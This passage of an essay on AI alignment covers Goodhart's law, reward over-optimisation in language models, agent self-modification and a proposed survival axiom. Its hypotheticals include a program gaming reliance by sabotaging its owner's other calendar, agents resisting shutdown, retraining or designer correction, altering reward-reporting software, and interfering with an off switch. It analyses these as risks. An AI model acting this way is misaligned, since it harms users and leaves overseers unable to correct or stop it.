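Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. A common version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could affect a calendar program whose designer measures reliance by how often the owner opens it:

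- Regressional: the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky. A company that keeps the version its users opened most may have picked the one whose users had a busy month.
- Extremal: the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. Opening the program five times a day suggests that it is useful, but opening it 200 times suggests that the owner can't cope without it.
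- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. People open useful programs often, and they also open a program that sends them pointless alerts.
- Adversarial: an agent deliberately games the proxy. The program might corrupt the owner's other calendar so that she has nowhere else to look.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to correct for, because a statistician can allow for luck. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the change comes suddenly as the search gets stronger.

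The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose measured reliance equals usefulness plus an independent error. If both follow the same normal distribution, programs that score 10 above average will be about 5 above average in usefulness, so choosing higher scores still helps. If very large errors are much more common than very large amounts of usefulness, nearly all the top scores come from errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that usefulness can then fall as scores rise among those top scores.

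The number of plans the agent considers also matters. Suppose useful help raises reliance by 3 and human welfare by 2, while weakening people's alternatives raises reliance by 5 and lowers welfare by 4. The agent always knows how to help, 1 in 100 of the plans it considers would weaken people's alternatives, and it picks whichever option raises reliance most. If it considers 10 plans, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a harmful one, and the average change in welfare is +1.4. If it considers 500, it almost certainly finds one, and the average is about −4. Average welfare turns negative at around 40 plans. Average reliance keeps rising as the agent considers more plans, so a company that measured only reliance would think the program was improving.

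*Vector Milagro*, the proposal that ties an AI's survival to that of living systems, asks which metrics could capture autonomy, reproduction and the creation of knowledge without running into Goodhart's law. Births and published papers are easy to count, but an AI optimising hard for them could raise both by forcing people to have children and publish papers. The proposal also stipulates that no sequence of actions can break the axiom and leave the AI working, and that searching for one wastes computing power. Stipulating this doesn't make it true, and an agent searching for something else could find such a sequence by accident.

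### When an incomplete goal does unlimited damage

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but limited resources prevent them from having as much as they like of everything. A robot raises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes as far as it can.

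Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

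The loss is limited in this example because the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. For unlimited loss, the theorem requires that:

- for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad;
- at least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough.

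A small example that meets both conditions has two attributes, reliance r and people's independence w. Utility is r + w, the resource constraint is eʳ + eʷ ≤ 2, and the robot's proxy is r alone.

| Reliance | Independence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.690 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

Reliance always stays below 0.6932, but the robot keeps giving up independence for ever smaller gains in reliance. Between the last two rows, it gives up about 3 units of independence for 0.003 units of reliance. If independence couldn't fall below −1, utility would never fall below −0.51 after the peak. The theorem is therefore most worrying for things that can get far worse, and for a robot that never treats a result as good enough.

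A designer could try to avoid the problem by specifying the goal more fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that this takes at least d/p bits of information when the objective scores only outcomes. Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome, and d measures the gap between a safe level of value and roughly what people would get from an agent that optimised an unrelated goal. If those two levels of value are 0.5 and 0.001, d is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be prohibitively large, and an instruction to survive would supply hardly any of that information.

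Their result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but it still treats each group of outcomes as independent of the others. Language models carry some of what they learn from one kind of situation to another, so the true requirement could be much lower.

### Over-optimised rewards

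Experiments on language models show the same rise and fall. Companies often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to track true quality. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the distance between the trained model and the original one, then declined.

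Later researchers found the same curve in methods that train on people's preferences without a reward model. The April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Giving the evaluator more reasoning ability does not necessarily make it more robust.

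The evidence on whether larger models over-optimise more is mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards and end up with higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones. But Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of trained model and found that size had only a weak effect. A model with 6.9 billion parameters also over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when neither used a separate reward model. A larger model doesn't necessarily mean a stronger search, since a company can train a large model with little optimisation pressure.

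*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites a proof that, if a policy can mix actions in any proportions, raising one reward can lower another unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Any informative measure of reliance that doesn't match human welfare exactly can therefore rise while welfare falls. The proof doesn't show that a search will find a policy with this effect.

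These experiments are only indirect evidence about a persistence axiom, because they concern the quality of answers, not how much people depend on a model. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating from their results, because their models were too weak to game a reward deliberately, as an agent trying to make itself indispensable would.

### What the agent counts as itself

An agent that must persist but has other goals will look for a way to persist that uses few resources. If the axiom counts copies, successors and stored files as the agent, an archived file that takes up part of one disk would satisfy it, whereas keeping the whole calendar service running might take 1,000 servers. A ten-line script that can send one email a year would also satisfy it, because the script can still affect the future. Neither would help a designer who wanted a durable service. But the file would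 help a designer who was worried that the agent would resist shutdown, because a program that counts an archived file as itself can let its owner switch it off.

If an agent can persist in a form that is easy to maintain, there is less reason to hope it would spare people because it depends on them. Suppose it puts a copy of the script in a sealed, solar-powered machine that would almost certainly survive human extinction. Once its chance of being lost along with humanity falls below its tolerance δ, the axiom no longer protects people. The agent can reach this point without learning to run power stations or chip factories, because it counts something smaller as itself. A paperclip maximiser that still needed people to make paperclips would keep them for that reason, but the axiom would give it no further reason to do so.

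A further problem is deciding what counts as a successor. A designer might require each new version to give the same answers as the old one to 95 per cent of 1,000 test questions. A strong search for better successors could then find one that passes this test but behaves differently everywhere else. Even if the search doesn't exploit the test, small changes add up. If each version keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's traits, and the losses are independent, the hundredth replacement has about 37 per cent of the original's traits.

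The designer could close these gaps by protecting only the running instance, but that version of the axiom forbids the agent from accepting a final shutdown. Mao's constraint has the opposite weakness, because an agent can still plan for its survival under a different description.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An agent that can edit its own code might remove the axiom, or keep the axiom and remove everything else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate such a change:

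- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its current utility function, and predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

Suppose the calendar program gets 0.6 utility a week for keeping the calendar orderly and has a discount factor of 0.9, so carrying on is worth 6. The program could rewrite its utility function to give 1 every week whatever happens. It would then stop tidying, and the calendar would be worth only 0.2 a week under the original function.

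| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 2 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only changes to itself that leave its behaviour optimal according to its original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it does not rule out other kinds of cheating. For example, a realistic chess program wouldn't rewrite its goal of winning, but it might alter the software that reports who has won.

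In the worst case, a hedonistic agent cares only about staying alive to enjoy its guaranteed reward, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Persistence would then be the only part of its original design left. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might instead become indifferent to shutdown, and they leave open what determines the outcome. It presumably depends partly on whether the agent expects its rewards to stop at shutdown.

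A realistic agent keeps its persistence axiom if the axiom is part of its utility function. It also resists its designers if they later decide that the axiom was a mistake.

### Whether pressure favours survival over restrictions

Survival helps with many goals, so a search for higher scores tends to preserve it. The same search tends to remove a restriction meant to accompany survival, such as leaving people's alternatives alone, because the restriction usually lowers the score. Suppose a company repeatedly copies versions of a program in proportion to their scores, and the restriction lowers a version's score by 10 per cent. If 1 version in 1,000 starts without the restriction, such versions are in the majority after 66 rounds. Accidents also remove careless versions. If half of all versions start out careless and accidents destroy half of the careless ones in each round, fewer than 1 in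 1,000 of the remaining versions are careless after ten rounds.

This asymmetry doesn't hold for every restriction. A realistic agent protects everything in its utility function, so one that values people's independence for its own sake would protect that value as firmly as its survival. It would not protect a rule that lies outside its utility function and lowers its expected utility. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent might stop exploring, or stop learning what people value, because both are a waste according to its current utility function. A restriction is therefore much more likely to last if the agent values what the restriction protects.

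Training can leave behaviours in place even when it doesn't reward them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites evidence that backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survive safety training best in the largest models. A restriction might also last if it rarely came up in training and so rarely lowered the agent's score.

Optimisation can also make an agent less likely to survive. Murphy's program gave up lives when it had others to spare. An agent's own estimate of danger is a proxy too, and a stronger search is more likely to find plans whose danger the agent underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans would bring large gains but are all too dangerous, and the agent wrongly judges 1 in 100 of them to be safe. If it checks only ten, it will probably see that they are all dangerous, but if it checks all 1,000, about ten will look safe and it may choose one. Selection among many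 agents would gradually remove those that make this mistake, but a single agent may not survive its first one.

### Limiting the search

A designer can avoid much of this by limiting how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, where λ sets the optimisation pressure, minus a penalty for departing from a default policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the default, however little information the designer provides. The proof requires that the best default policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

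The reliance example shows the same effect. Suppose that by default the agent does nothing 90 per cent of the time, helps 9.9 per cent of the time and weakens people's alternatives 0.1 per cent of the time. Doing nothing changes neither reliance nor welfare.

| λ | Chance of helping | Chance of weakening alternatives | Average reliance | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
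| 1 | 65% | 5% | 2.21 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 64% | 35% | 3.66 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 4.60 | −2.82 |

A moderate setting does far better than either extreme, but reliance rises in every row, so the designer needs another way to tell when to stop. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities limits how much good it can do. An axiom that required a chance of surviving for ever would conflict with that limit, because the agent would have to keep lowering its hazard. An axiom with a fixed horizon and a tolerance would be more compatible with the limit.

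Hard limits enforced outside the agent are probably a stronger protection. A calendar program with no access to its owner's other calendar can't corrupt that calendar, however long it searches. A filter that judges plans one at a time is less reliable against a strong search. If the filter wrongly passes 1 harmful plan in 1,000 and the agent submits 3,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95 per cent, if the errors are independent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot helps people if it leaves every attribute outside its proxy unchanged, but this is difficult to enforce when nobody has a full list of those attributes.

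Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that people then keep gaining until the attributes people value most are about equally worth improving. This requires that each proxy covers what people currently care about most, that the robot doesn't waste resources, and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. At each update, people can also send an "off" signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the robot must not interfere with people's ability to adjust its goal. An agent with a persistence axiom would have a reason to interfere whenever it expected the "off" signal to be final, so the company would also have to keep the switch out of the agent's reach.
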